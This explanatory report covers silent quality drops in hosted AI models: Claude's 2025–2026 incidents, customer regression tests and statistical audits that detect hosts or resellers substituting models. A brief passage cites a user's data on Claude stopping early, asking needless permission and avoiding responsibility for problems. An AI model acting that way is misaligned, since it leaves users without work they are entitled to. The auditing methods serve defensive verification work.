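Providers can respond quickly when servers fail outright. On 27 November 2026, Anthropic first reported failing requests to a newer model at 10:34 and announced a fix at 10:40, according to its incident report, *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2*. But a server still reports success when it returns a worse answer. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that tools that monitor only errors and delays cannot detect such a decline, such as when a travel assistant occasionally fails to follow an instruction to list non-stop flights first.

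Complaints were the earliest sign, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback. In 2025 users began complaining in early August, but the company did not open an investigation until late that month. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had looked routine. In 2026 each change again affected a different group of users at a different time, and the combined effect looked like a vague general decline.

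Customers waited even longer for an explanation. The description of the misrouting in Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), is dated 9 September, 35 days after the fault began. The same notice described the token-selection bug but not the stray characters, even though a week earlier Anthropic had reversed the change that caused them.

The company's own evaluations were little help. In 2025 they were noisy, and Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so a faulty server could still score well. Small losses are hard to detect in any case. Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a benchmark and the 3% drop means a fall from 50% to 47%. With the same error rates as in the insurer example, an auditor would need

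n = [ (1.645 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.842 × √(0.47 × 0.53)) ÷ 0.03 ]² ≈ 1,716

tasks. An outside tracker of Claude Code, described in *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, runs 50 a day. At that pace the test would take 34 days, and the length limit lasted four. Anthropic can afford much larger tests, and it can reduce the noise by running the same tasks with and without one line of the prompt.

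The bug that deleted reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so larger tests would not have exposed it. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but the software developer Willison (2026), writing the day after the postmortem, had 11 open and estimated spending more time prompting in them than in new ones.

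Privacy rules also slowed the 2025 investigation. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so they could not examine many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. A PeerReview witness, by contrast, can read a node's whole log. In a service like Claude's, that log would contain customers' code and private questions, and there are good reasons not to let staff browse it freely.

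### What users had documented

Before the April postmortem, Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. Claw Times, citing a report in The Register, says she found that the average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. It also reports that a script for detecting when Claude stopped early, asked for permission or avoided responsibility for a problem recorded no cases before 8 March, then about 10 a day through the end of the month. In *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, InfoQ judges that these symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic later named, though the postmortem does not confirm every claim.

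Users were less reliable on causes. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) links the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning. Claude produced this write-up from the user's data, and it has the same session totals. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display. Saved transcripts would no longer contain the reasoning, so anyone using them to measure it could be misled. This is a fair objection to estimates of how much the model reasoned, but not to counts of file reads, which are tool calls.

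The user behind that write-up also found that Claude's work was already getting worse in February, before any of the three changes in the postmortem. One possible reason, which Cherny mentioned, is that Opus 4.6 had been setting the length of its own reasoning since 9 February. The postmortem does not discuss this. One user's experience is weak evidence of a general decline, but if there was one in February, Anthropic has not explained it.

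Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Anthropic's 3% figure is compatible with this because it covers only the effect of the length limit on one evaluation, and Anthropic gave no figure for the other two changes.

According to Nolan, Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and some users said they felt "gaslit". Fortune covered the complaints on 14 April in Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Anthropic published its postmortem nine days later, about seven weeks after the first change, a delay that a software consultant noted in LeadDev. It reset all subscribers' usage limits the same day, but some customers said they had already cancelled.

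### Whether the remedies fit the causes

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic replaced the approximate token search with an exact one and added a check for unexpected characters before each release. It also promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on the live service, and better tools for tracing user reports without weakening privacy. The continuous live tests are the best fit for the misrouting fault, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server would have found nothing wrong.

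The events of 2026 suggest these measures helped but did not cover enough of the system. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API and the servers running the models were unaffected. But its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported, because the faults were now in the product built around the model.

The most convincing remedy announced in April 2026 is the one for system prompts. Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's prompt, and a broader set revealed the 3% loss. It also promised trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality. A longer internal trial alone might not have helped, since the length limit had already been through weeks of testing.

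In response to the bug that deleted reasoning, Anthropic wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code. Yet a change in how the program displayed reasoning had suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested public versions. Better code review looks more promising, because when Anthropic gave its review tool the faulty change along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, though Opus 4.6 did not. The published remedies do not include tests of sessions left idle.

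Anthropic's tests did detect a small loss of quality from the lower effort setting, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. A gradual release could have revealed that sooner if someone had acted on the early complaints.

### Pinned versions and customers' own tests

Customers can pin a model, which means requesting a fixed version instead of the newest one. Around the time of the 2025 faults, Anthropic's *Models overview* recommended this for production software "to ensure consistent behavior" and gave a dated version of Sonnet 4 as an example. Pinning could not prevent the misrouting, because it fixes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) but not the servers that handle requests. Later that year, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* still described models with the same date as unchanging and identical on all platforms.

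By late 2026 Anthropic's documentation was more precise. *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights and configuration behind a model's name will not change, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can. It also says that if a stable model starts behaving differently, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. The misrouting and the token-selection bug were infrastructure faults, so pinning a model version would not have helped. It would not have helped with the 2026 faults either, because they were in Claude Code. Developers who called the same models through the API from their own software avoided the 2026 faults.

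Pinning does protect against a provider replacing one version with another. For example, the share of GPT-4's code that was directly runnable fell from 52% to 10% between the March and June 2023 versions. The study behind these figures compared two explicitly different versions, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out, although *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites the drop as a decline without any change of version.

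Other providers also appear to make unannounced changes. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked about earlier cases, two providers did not reply and two would not give details. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, and customers have no practical way to check that a pinned version has not changed.

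That leaves customers to run their own regression tests, which check whether something that used to work still does. Chishti and colleagues propose that a deployer write down what its product requires, group test prompts by risk, and block an update if any group misses its required score. A programming assistant might have to pass 95% of its database tests, produce valid data files every time and commit no security violations. Scoring each group separately prevents a gain in one from hiding a loss in another.

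In a trial with 25 prompts, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent change to the servers. The evidence is thin, because they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

A deployer can block an update only if the provider offers a choice. When the provider changes the servers behind a fixed name, a test can at most alert the deployer, who then needs another model or a manual process to fall back on. Small test sets also miss rare faults. In *Prompt Regression Testing*, on OpenAI's developer forum, one user describes keeping a "canary set" of five to eight typical inputs. If misrouting were independent across requests, the chance of at least one in eight being misrouted would have been 6% in early August 2025 and 75% in the worst hour. A misrouted request might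 still have produced an answer that passed the test.

### Speed, cost and "just implementation details"

Customers' tests can show that quality has fallen, but not what the provider gained in return. In *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs and Accountability in Distributed ML Systems*, Cooper, Levy and De Sa (2021) argue that these systems constantly trade accuracy for speed or lower cost, and that people outside the engineering team should be able to examine how engineers make that trade-off. Otherwise, decisions that affect the public are treated as "just implementation details".

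Their main example is the self-driving car, which may have to act before its sensors agree. In 2018, the software in an Uber test car went more than six seconds without reaching a decision before the car hit a pedestrian. The software was both slow and inaccurate, so the fault was clear without detailed evidence. They argue that in less clear cases, investigators will need tools that can distinguish a bug from a deliberate choice.

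All six of Anthropic's faults involved some measure to save time or computing power, although a load-balancing change only worsened existing misrouting.

| Fault | Efficiency measure involved | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Spreading load between servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025, longer on some platforms |
| Stray characters | Speed optimisation on TPU servers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 |
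| Missing top token | Approximate search | Late August to 4 September 2025 (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) |
| Lower reasoning effort | Shorter waits | 4 March to 7 April 2026 |
| Deleted reasoning | Cheaper return to idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April 2026 |
| Length limit | Fewer output tokens | 16 to 20 April 2026 |

The use of approximate search is a good example of why such choices need regular review. Anthropic had adopted it because exact search was too slow. While investigating the bug, engineers discovered that exact search was no longer too slow, so approximate search had been adding risk for little benefit.

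Anthropic said in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and in 2026 that "we never intentionally degrade our models". Anthropic knew that medium effort performed slightly worse, so lowering the effort setting is consistent with the second statement only if "models" excludes the settings used for them in a product. But Anthropic announced the change and let users reverse it, which is close to the openness that Cooper, Levy and De Sa want.

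The motive for deleting old reasoning is harder to judge. In its postmortem, Anthropic gives the purpose as reducing delay in one passage and reducing users' costs in another. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company was cutting its own costs. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure but that the Claude Code problems had specific technical causes. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, but they could if Anthropic had recorded before the release what it expected to save, who would benefit and how much quality it was prepared to lose. Cooper, Levy and De Sa want policymakers to examine trade-offs like these in high-stakes systems such as cars. For a programming tool, a large customer could ask for the same record in its contract.

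## Audits of companies that serve the same model

Claude's users could compare the service only with their own records of its past behaviour. Customers of an open model, whose weights anyone can download, can also compare companies, because many companies run the same weights on their own servers. Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is an open model meant for agents, programs in which a model works through a task by calling software tools. After its release, users told Moonshot AI that the model's tool calls were unreliable.

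### What the Kimi verifier measures

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* is a public test that sends each host the same 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot AI's own service. It measures two things. One is whether the model calls a tool at the same points as it does on the official service. The score is

F1 = 2 × matching calls ÷ (host's calls + official calls)

and would be 100% if the two services called tools on exactly the same requests. The other is the share of the host's calls that are well formed, meaning that they fit the format the request specified.

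It is often unclear when a model should call a tool. In a sample from *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for the benchmark in the testing tool EvalScope, a user chats in riddles about an image, and the model can search the web or fetch a page. The official service did neither, so the benchmark counts a search as a mistake.

Moonshot AI's results of 15 November 2025 for one version of K2 included these:

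| Host or software | Agreement with official service (F1) | Tool calls | Well formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | baseline | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84% |

By the formula, about 485 of Nebius's calls matched official ones, so it missed nearly 800 of the 1,274 calls the official service made. With a second version of the model, K2 Thinking, a host called Chutes made almost every call the official service made, plus about 1,750 that the official service did not make.

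Moonshot AI also ran its own service against the baseline several times. The service averaged 84% for the first version and 76% for K2 Thinking, short of 100% because the model picks its tokens partly at random. The company therefore set the pass marks at 80% and 73%. It chose these marks by judgement, and their false-alarm rate is unknown. One host failed on K2 Thinking with 72.2%.

Moonshot AI also competes with the companies it grades. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the results beside a recommendation of Moonshot AI's own service. But anyone can rerun the test, since the code and half of the requests are public. A host could, however, recognise those requests and treat them with special care.

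### Three faults in the prompt

A contributor to vLLM, the open-source serving program, investigated why K2 performed so badly on it. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, only 218 tool calls succeeded in the first run, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot AI's service. The weights were the same, and the contributor traced the failures to three mismatches between K2 and the software around it.

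In the worst mismatch, vLLM left out the marker that should end K2's prompts and open the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the settings that a model's files declared, and K2's files had not declared the one that adds this marker. In another mismatch, vLLM converted empty messages in the conversation history into a small data structure, and K2's template printed the structure's code into the prompt.

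The last problem was in how vLLM parsed the model's output. K2 is supposed to label a tool call "functions.search:2", but if earlier messages contained labels in another style, it sometimes wrote "search:2". vLLM's parser couldn't read that label and discarded the call. Moonshot AI's service avoided the problem by renaming old labels before passing them to the model, but other hosts didn't know they needed to do this.

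After Moonshot AI's engineers corrected the model's files, vLLM made 1,007 successful calls and its F1 score rose to 83.6%, about as close to the baseline as the official service. Another 318 calls failed, and the contributor found that the model sometimes called tools the request had not offered. The official service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked. Four commercial hosts had almost the same share of well-formed calls as unmodified open-source software, between 72% and 73%, so they may simply have lacked such a component too.

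A service can lose more than 80% of its successful tool calls while running exactly the model it advertises, so a test that flags a host does not prove that the host is running a different model.

### The 2026 version

Moonshot AI released a broader test in April 2026. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many odd benchmark scores came from hosts or users running the model with the wrong settings, so the new version checks settings first. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes how the test sends short requests with, for example, a wrong temperature, and passes the host only if it rejects them with an error. A host that accepts the wrong value may return worse answers without the customer knowing why.

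Five benchmarks then cover text in images, other visual questions, competition mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics problems need very long answers, which expose memory faults and the effects of quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and money). The evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot AI also gives hosts early access to new models, works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang on fixes, and promised a public leaderboard.

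Differences between hosts also occur with models other than K2. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) reproduces OpenRouter's scores for one DeepSeek model in September 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. DeepSeek's own service scored 81% on a tool-calling benchmark and 90% on a set of science questions. DigitalOcean, serving the same weights, scored 58% and 75%.

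### Auditing as a statistical test

Benchmarks measure the quality of answers, but a customer may want to know only whether the answers came from the model they are paying for. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to the company hosting the model and to a trusted copy of it, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from one distribution.

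They needed a measure of distance between two sets of text. The one that worked best compares two answers position by position and counts how many characters or tokens match. The distance is then

D = (average match within the reference set) + (average match within the host's set) − 2 × (average match between the sets)

Suppose two reference answers to a prompt match at 30% of positions on average, and two of the host's answers also match at 30%, but a reference answer and a host answer match at only 20%. Then D = 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the host ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and D would be near zero. To check whether a D of 0.2 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often D is at least that large.

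With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that the team had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so chance alone would produce fewer than one flag on average. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says no host saw the work before its release.

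Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. The output of its version of one Llama model differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. The sample answers suggest that the cause was a lower temperature, which makes a model's output less varied, rather than a substituted model. Asked three times to continue a passage about a book, Perplexity's endpoint gave the same publisher and year each time, while the reference copy's answers varied.

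A dishonest host could also notice ten identical requests in a row, which look unlike ordinary traffic, and send them to the real model, or it could use a cheaper model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a test that sends each prompt once. The auditor generates many answers to the same prompt on a local copy of the real model, sorts them by how predictable their words are, and checks where the host's answer falls in the order. If the models are the same, the host's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere. Over many prompts, a cluster of the host's answers at one end indicates that the models differ.

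### Resellers of closed models

A customer of a closed model has no local copy and may be buying from a company the developer has not authorised. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell to some countries, including China, and many researchers find official prices high. Resellers offer these customers "shadow APIs", which they claim pass requests on to GPT-5 or Gemini. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

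The team bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers, 24 endpoints in all. They used the fingerprinting program LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose replies are most similar. At 11 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model, and at 3 more it was the advertised model but an unusually poor match. The "GPT-5" sold by two resellers most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

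The accuracy results are hard to reconcile with the fingerprint match to GLM-4-9B. Those two GPT-5 endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official service on a set of competition mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. Either the fingerprint was wrong or the resellers did not handle all questions the same way.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three resellers passed the fingerprint check, but accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 83.82% on Google's service to about 37% on theirs. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. However, the three resellers' answers matched Google's almost equally often, between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time, so the drops may also have a common cause, such as a shared supplier or a quirk of the test. Whatever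 the cause, a medical paper that relied on one of these resellers would have reported Gemini results that readers couldn't reproduce.

Zhang and colleagues say that a gap in accuracy or speed shows that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official one, but not why. A fingerprint match with another model supports a claim of substitution without proving it. They call such a case a "deceptive model claim", but say that the term describes the mismatch and doesn't establish the operator's intent. They also can't tell a replaced model from a quantized or retrained one. Passing the tests is inconclusive too, because a good enough imitation could pass and a reseller can change suppliers the next day. They do not extend the endpoint results to the other 14 services.

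In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints. The rate can be much higher when an honest service uses different settings from the reference, and resellers rarely publish their settings.

### Many ways to be honest

A model's name doesn't specify how a host runs it. Each host chooses a default temperature and how precisely to store the weights. It may also exclude unlikely tokens, lower the scores of words that have already appeared so that the model repeats itself less, and put its own instructions before every request. All of these choices change the text, and hosts often don't document them.

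An honest host's answers can therefore follow any of a family of distributions, so the auditor has a composite null hypothesis. The host is innocent if any legitimate configuration of the named model could have produced its answers. An auditor who compares the host with only one configuration will accuse honest companies, but raising the threshold until every legitimate configuration passes may mean that the audit catches nobody.

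Model Equality Testing has both raised false alarms and missed substitutions. In one comparison, which varied the instructions and temperature, it flagged honest endpoints in 29 of 30 trials. In another, researchers set its threshold to cover a wide pool of legitimate configurations, and it never detected a host that used another model for 10% of requests. Both comparisons come from teams promoting rival tests. The second team adapted the method to use fewer answers per prompt, though a version closer to the original did no better.

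### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a host's settings shift all of its answers together, whereas occasionally substituting another model adds a few odd answers to an otherwise normal batch. Its test removes the common shift and counts the odd answers that remain. The test requires the weights of the model the host claims to serve, but only text from the host.

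First, the auditor runs the named model over each returned answer and measures how surprising every token is, as the negative logarithm of its probability. The score for the whole answer is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

where the model's own probabilities give the expected value and the standard deviation. For example, imagine an answer of 100 tokens in which the model always gave one candidate a probability of 1/2 and two others 1/4 each. Choosing the likely token adds 1 bit of surprise and choosing either of the others adds 2. The expected total is 150 bits with a standard deviation of 5. An answer that took an unlikely token 68 times has 168 bits, so z = 18 ÷ 5 = 3.6, which would be very rare if the named model had written it.

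Next, the auditor looks for the temperature that best fits the batch. The software recalculates every score at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the scores add up to nearly zero. If a host runs the model at a slightly higher temperature than usual, all its answers initially look slightly surprising, and this step removes that effect. It also removes part of the shift caused by penalties and hidden instructions.

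Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a threshold for this count, the auditor runs the real model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates honest audits of each. For every configuration, the software finds the count that 95% of honest audits stay within, then uses the largest of these counts as the threshold. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 out of 200, so an endpoint with 8 answers above 3 fails.

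Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints run by hosts they classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Google's Gemma-4-31B. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any endpoint and below 1% on most. The "honest" label is a reasonable assumption, based on what the hosts advertised and a short test of whether they obeyed the temperature setting.

To measure detection, they mixed real answers from cheaper models into answers from the named one. These are the detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests, when the substitute wrote 10% of the answers:

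| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller relative) | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (mixture-of-experts relative) | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The most tempting substitute, last year's version of the same product, is also the hardest to detect. The test's detection rate stayed at zero with 400 requests, and even when the old model wrote a quarter of the long answers, the test caught it only 7% of the time. Yet the same old model was fairly easy to catch when it came from a different host, so a test's success depends on how the substitute is served as well as on which model it is.

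The results depend just as much on which configurations are in the pool. Qwen's developer applies a repetition penalty on its own endpoint. When the team left penalties out of the pool, the test flagged the developer's genuine service in 26.9% of audits of short answers. Another host openly adds its own instructions to every request, and whether it is honest depends on what customers think they are buying. API-TAIL flagged this host in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

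### KBF

API-TAIL can't test Claude or GPT, because their weights are secret. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the official service as the reference, with questions near the limit of what the model can answer consistently. All good models give the correct height of Everest, and none gives a consistent number of seats for an obscure village hall. The test uses questions between these extremes, which a model answers the same way every time, though some of those answers are wrong. The wrong answers are particularly useful, because another model is unlikely to make the same mistake.

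The auditor asks the official service to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, then asks about each one again under different instructions and settings, and keeps only the questions whose answers are stable. Since some answers still vary, the auditor puts the remaining questions to the official service once more and counts how many answers change. For Claude Opus 4.6, 4.3% of the answers to 681 questions changed. KBF allows for chance error in that measurement by using a cautious upper limit on the rate, here about 6.5%. It flags a reseller if a service with that upper-limit rate would produce at least as many mismatches less than 5% of the time. For this model, that means a mismatch rate of just over 8%.

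Across 16 models, KBF caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class, and it raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. With five models under six combinations of instructions, temperature and added documents, it caught all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials. LLMmap, the program used in the reseller study, raised 19 false alarms in the same 30 trials. The 45.83% figure is therefore harder to interpret, because some of the 11 mismatches could reflect hidden instructions or settings.

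If the true false-alarm rate were 10%, sixteen trials could still fairly often produce no false alarms. Fang and colleagues later ran 28 more trials on a larger set of models, also without a false alarm. If all 74 honest trials were independent, the true rate would probably be below 4%.

KBF is less sensitive to partial substitution than API-TAIL. With two rounds of questions, it reached a 95% detection rate only when the reseller diverted 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model of similar class. But an audit costs only about $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, excluding the cost of preparing the questions. An auditor can also write new questions at any time, which makes them harder for a reseller to recognise.

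In a field test, Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms. Two of the seven were near the threshold and are weak evidence, since up to 5% of honest endpoints could fail by chance. The other five were not near it. On one platform, the answers from Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the official answers on 47.9% of questions, while those from GPT-5.4 matched the official answers as well as the official service's own did. Six of the seven flagged endpoints were for Claude models.

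Seven platforms sold the same Claude models at two prices. KBF flagged the cheaper Opus on five of them and the more expensive Opus on only one. Zhang and colleagues had found no link between price and lost accuracy across their 24 endpoints, but a comparison within one platform is more informative because it holds the seller and the advertised model constant. The difference between the tiers is hard to explain by chance, but it doesn't show what the cheaper tier runs. Fang and colleagues call KBF a screening method whose flags show only inconsistency with the reference.

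### What a customer can do with a flag

A customer with a failed audit can show that an endpoint's answers, on a given day and set of prompts, differed from the reference by more than the tested legitimate configurations explain, but not which model produced them. The audit may have failed because the host substituted a cheaper model, which is the fraud the customer suspected, or because the prompt lacked a marker or the host added its own instructions.

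Because few hosts cheat, a single flag is even weaker evidence of cheating. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 hosts substitute models, and that a test flags 69% of them and 5% of the honest hosts. It would flag about 35 cheating hosts and 48 honest ones. Repeating the audit with new prompts would clear most hosts that had failed by chance, but a host flagged because of an unusual configuration would fail again.

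Evidence of intent would have to come from the company's own routing rules, logs or staff messages, which customers rarely see. A cooperative provider could offer stronger checks on individual answers, for instance by sharing its random seed. Even without such help, a flag gives a customer grounds to ask for an explanation or move to another host. Moving is often easy when the model is open, so a host can lose business over bad results without anyone having to prove fraud.

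A deployer with some bargaining power can also make an audit more informative by having the contract fix the model version, number format, default settings and any added instructions. The auditor then no longer has to allow for every configuration an honest host might choose, so the test can use a lower threshold and catch smaller substitutions. Repeated failures would be evidence that the host broke the contract, whether through fraud or a mistake.

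## Proposals for proving which model produced an answer

Anyone auditing a host by its text alone has to allow for random variation from sampling. If the host shares its random seed, most of that variation disappears. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues released Token-DiFR, a method that uses the seed to check an answer token by token.

### Checking an answer with a shared seed

Most current serving programs, including vLLM, pick tokens by adding noise to the model's scores. For each candidate token *i*, the software takes the logit *l*, adds a random number *g* multiplied by the temperature *T*, and chooses the candidate with the highest total:

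z(i) = l(i) + T × g(i)

The random numbers follow a distribution that ensures each candidate is chosen with exactly its assigned probability. The seed determines all of these numbers, so a checker with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed adds the same random numbers to the logits. Only small rounding differences in the logits can then change the choice.

The checker feeds the prompt and the host's finished answer into a trusted copy of the model and works out, at each position, which token the copy would have picked after the host's previous tokens. It doesn't generate a second answer, because one early difference would change everything after it. The copy can process all positions at once, so checking is often three to five times as fast as writing the answer.

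The score for each position is the total for the checker's choice minus the total for the host's token. Here is an invented example at temperature 1:

| Position | Host's token | Checker's choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Your": 8.0 + 0.9 = 8.9 | the same | 0 |
| 2 | "claim": 6.10 + 1.20 = 7.30 | "request": 6.90 + 0.42 = 7.32 | 0.02 |
| 3 | "failed": 5.0 + 0.3 = 5.3 | "succeeded": 6.5 + 1.1 = 7.6 | 2.3 |

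The average is (0 + 0.02 + 2.3) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77. The second position was nearly a tie, so rounding could easily have changed which token was chosen. Rounding seldom produces a gap as large as 2.3, so the third position suggests a different model or setting. But honest servers occasionally produce such gaps, so the checker averages over hundreds or thousands of tokens and compares the result with averages from trusted runs. The software also caps each score to keep a single extreme value from determining the result.

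### What Token-DiFR detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with up to 30 billion parameters. They report that over 98% of tokens match when the host is honest, although this fell to 97% when the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, ran on one type of NVIDIA chip and the checker used another. Models quantized to 4 bits still matched on 92% to 93% of tokens, so the evidence of quantization comes from a small minority of tokens.

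The team measured detection by AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from a misconfigured server scores worse than one from an honest server. A value of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Change to the server | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
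|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored attention data in 8 bits | 0.922 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

An AUC covers every possible alarm threshold, including some that would flag many honest hosts. When the team considered only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, the 4-bit figure at 300 tokens fell to 0.977, and the temperature change became undetectable even with 10,000 tokens. The honest runs in this comparison came from two types of chip, and the difference between the chips hid the effect of the small temperature change. When both sides used the same chip and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

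A simpler test, which averages how surprising the host's tokens are and needs no seed, did detect the temperature change. But a host can pass that test with a quantized model by lowering the temperature until the average looks right. When the team tried this, the simpler test was barely better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked well.

Even with a shared seed, someone must still decide which configurations count as honest, as in text-only audits. In the team's raw scores, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 0.06 when run honestly on software from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while the 4-bit version running on vLLM averaged 0.05. The team left the Hugging Face runs out of its main results for this model and says that users must decide whether such differences are acceptable.

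The same difficulty arose when the team checked five public hosts of a small Llama model at temperature zero, which requires no seed. Groq and SiliconFlow scored about as expected for their advertised number formats. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the gap. A dishonest host could also pass by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero. To check ordinary traffic, the customer needs a host that accepts a seed with each request and discloses how its software samples.

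### Fingerprints of internal values

A checker can get stronger evidence from fewer tokens if the host also records some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a fingerprint of the final layer's largest activations that takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens. The checker runs the model over the finished text and compares fingerprints, allowing for rounding.

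In its own tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false positives. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single fixed threshold misses subtle changes such as quantization, but that its fingerprints worked well with a threshold fitted to each model. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection and detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens.

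A matching fingerprint shows that the host ran the right model over the text, but not that the model wrote it. A host could have a model that needs less compute write the answer and then run the right model over it, a trick that Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, calls laundering. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves the host nothing, since it must still run the right model. By their figures, however, reading a finished text is several times faster than writing one, so laundering could still save compute. Token-DiFR detects laundering because the substitute model's tokens would not fit the seed.

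Checking a fingerprint also takes a GPU. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The host commits to all its activations by publishing a short value that prevents it from changing them later. The client then picks some layers, and the host must reveal values from them and prove that those values match the commitment. For a Llama 2 model, this added 0.97% to the host's running time and 0.12% for the client. The client has to trust whoever generated the system's public parameters, because anyone who kept the secret numbers behind them could forge proofs. The guarantee that the answer is correct is only statistical and depends on which layers the client picks. Baser and colleagues note that the commitment checks alone do not establish where the values came from.

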